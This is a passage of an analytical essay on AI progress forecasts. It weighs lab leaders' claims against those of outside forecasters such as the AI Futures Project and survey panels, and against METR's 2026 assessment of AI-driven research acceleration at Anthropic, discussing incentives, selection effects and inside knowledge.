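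The choice of claims also biases the table toward failures. These nine are prominent because they were bold, and bold forecasts fail more often than modest ones. Greenblatt looked into the 90% figure because it seemed wrong, while modest forecasts that come true get little coverage. The table also omits the Anthropic founders' early belief in scaling up AI, which served them very well, because it had no deadline.

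A proper test would collect every dated forecast that lab leaders made over some period, before anyone knew the outcomes. It would then compare their errors with those of outsiders who answered the same questions at the same time. Without such a test, three forecasts that proved too early could have come from executives who were either exaggerating or sincere but too optimistic.

### Forecasters with other incentives

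Kokotajlo's group, now called the AI Futures Project, publishes the most detailed outside forecasts. He has shown that he is not easily swayed by money. When he left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. But he and his colleagues have other motives. They want governments to slow AI development, and a slowdown sounds more urgent if the danger is near. A group famous for a scenario called *AI 2027* would also benefit if 2027 turned out to be right.

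The group revises its dates every few months. It defines an "automated coder" as a system so good that a lab would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A "superhuman AI researcher" is harder to build. A lab that had one would rather rely entirely on AI than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| When | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
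|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's forecasters have moved their dates in both directions. During the second half of 2025, Lifland pushed back his median for AI that beats top experts at almost everything from 2033 to 2035. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved dates closer, mainly because of new models. The forecasters estimated that the length of task AI can complete, as measured by METR, was doubling about every four months, whereas they had previously assumed five and a half.

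They also gave a little weight to the opinions of researchers at AI companies, some of whom were "doubling down" on early dates in private as well as in public. They reasoned that if nobody inside the labs expected an automated coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the expectations of insiders who do must be some evidence for it. Repeating these dates in private also suggests that the researchers are sincere, because a claim invented for investors would serve no purpose in a private conversation between researchers.

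In August the AI Futures Project estimated when an automated coder would arrive from three different trends: how much AI speeds up programmers, how long a task it can complete, and how much money the leading lab earns. All three gave similar dates. However, the first drew on two surveys of Anthropic's own staff, whose estimates of the speed-up rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The forecasters assumed that staff exaggerate, but reasoned that the trend would be much the same if the exaggeration stayed constant. The two surveys also covered different groups of staff and averaged the answers differently.

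The largest revision followed METR's examination of Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as in the past. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI itself accounted for a 1.7-fold acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. Every author now thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They see a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

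That makes these outsiders more aggressive than OpenAI, which is aiming for a less demanding milestone in March 2028. Evidently, people can predict an early date without having an AI company to promote. But their forecast doesn't independently confirm the labs' claims, because the evidence that changed their minds came from inside Anthropic.

Larger panels have given much later dates. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could outperform humans at every task by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the date at 2060. No company's fundraising depended on these answers, but an estimate that moves by 13 years in one year is a poor standard for measuring anyone's bias. The milestone is also broader than automated AI research, since it includes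 physical tasks.

### When outsiders were too slow

Anyone who treats missed deadlines as evidence that company leaders exaggerate should also treat milestones reached early as evidence about the leaders' critics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. The participants had good reason to be accurate and no product to sell. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated AI scores on several standard tests.

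Some of Greenblatt's predictions also underestimated progress. In late 2025 he expected that AI would probably need another year or more to nearly master tests such as SWE-Bench. About six months later, Clark reported a best score of 93.9% on SWE-Bench. Greenblatt also thought that by early 2027 AI might make research engineers at the labs about twice as fast. Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the Anthropic assessment, has since estimated that Anthropic's staff were working perhaps ten times as fast in autumn 2026.

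1. AI models improve because labs use more computing power and because they find better methods. AI's own work speeds up mainly the methods, so if AI doubles the overall pace, methods must be improving two to three times as fast.
2. Better methods require both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in researchers' work has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, which is roughly four to nine times.
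3. Easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster, so keeping up the new pace takes a bit more again.

Cotra stresses that the result is very uncertain, and the second step depends on a simple economic formula. But even the bottom of the range is double what Greenblatt expected, and the date came sooner. He helped Cotra with the modelling, so he has presumably changed his mind too.

Progress has been most dramatic in mathematics. When the research group Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath test in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated. These scores don't prove that any particular forecast was wrong, but they show that a low score one year can be a poor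 guide to the next. AI may not improve as quickly at work that a computer cannot check, which Hassabis expects to be harder to automate.

Outside forecasters tend to extend past trends, but those trends have changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Even an honest, disinterested forecaster who extended the earlier data in a straight line would have predicted slower progress than occurred.

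### Selection and inside knowledge

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, conducted in August and September 2025, about whether AI would automate AI research. Seven worked at leading labs, four had left them, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Most of those at the labs saw a fairly clear path to automation through steady improvement. Academics were more divided, and several thought it would take a conceptual breakthrough. Almost everyone accepted that AI might one day improve itself, and only two clearly dismissed the idea.

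Interviewees explained this split in different ways. Some sceptics said that labs answer to investors, so they have a reason to overpromise. Lab researchers said that "deep believers" often leave universities to join labs. One attributed the split to first-hand experience of how fast AI had improved, having watched colleagues' objections prove false one after another. Academics also have incentives to be sceptical. One described scepticism as part of academic culture, and another said that anyone who raises the subject of runaway AI progress risks looking like a crackpot.

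The selection effect alone can create a wide gap between forecasts from inside and outside the labs. Say five equally honest researchers expect an automated AI researcher in 2027, 2029, 2032, 2038 and 2050. If the first two join labs because they find the prospect exciting, the median forecast is 2028 inside the labs and 2038 outside. A survey would find this ten-year gap even though nobody had changed their mind or misled anyone. If the technology then arrived in 2032, the median of all five forecasts, the labs would appear to have hyped it and the academics would appear out of touch.

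Inside knowledge also leads to earlier dates when AI is improving quickly, because lab researchers use new models before the public sees them. The gap between what researchers and the public see may widen, since 17 of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to keep to themselves more of the AI systems best at coding and research. Selection and commercial motives should also make forecasts earlier but, unlike inside knowledge, not more accurate.

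Former employees could help separate the effects of experience and incentives. They have worked inside a lab but no longer draw a salary from it, although they may still own shares. They should agree with current staff if only experience matters, and sound more like academics if only present incentives do. The four in the study held mixed views, which do little to separate the two explanations.

Only 25 of the 182 people invited to the study took part, and many came through personal recommendations. One author developed the categories alone, and the team used Claude, a product of one of the companies under discussion, to classify some of the answers. The study is good evidence of the reasons researchers give for disagreeing, but not a reliable guide to how many hold each view.

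People can also misjudge how much AI speeds up their own work. In an experiment that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with the tools. In May, METR (2026) argued for giving little weight to the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report because of its small sample, the framing of its questions and METR's earlier research on such surveys. An employee's report of working 12 times as fast deserves the same caution.

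METR's assessment of Anthropic comes closest to a direct test of whether enthusiasm or money alone explains the company's claims, because it gave outsiders much of what insiders knew. METR found a large acceleration, which counts against that explanation. It even thought that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called it "plausible" that the acceleration exceeded a factor of 2.

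Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it. Lifland and colleagues say METR would not be surprised by a true figure anywhere between 1.3 and 3.

The assessment also supports some of Anthropic's claims more than others. The acceleration METR measured took place between October 2025 and October 2026, so inside knowledge of it could have informed Anthropic's warnings in the summer and autumn of 2026. Amodei could not have known about it in March 2025, when he forecast that AI would soon write 90% of code and Anthropic told the White House to expect powerful AI as soon as late 2026.
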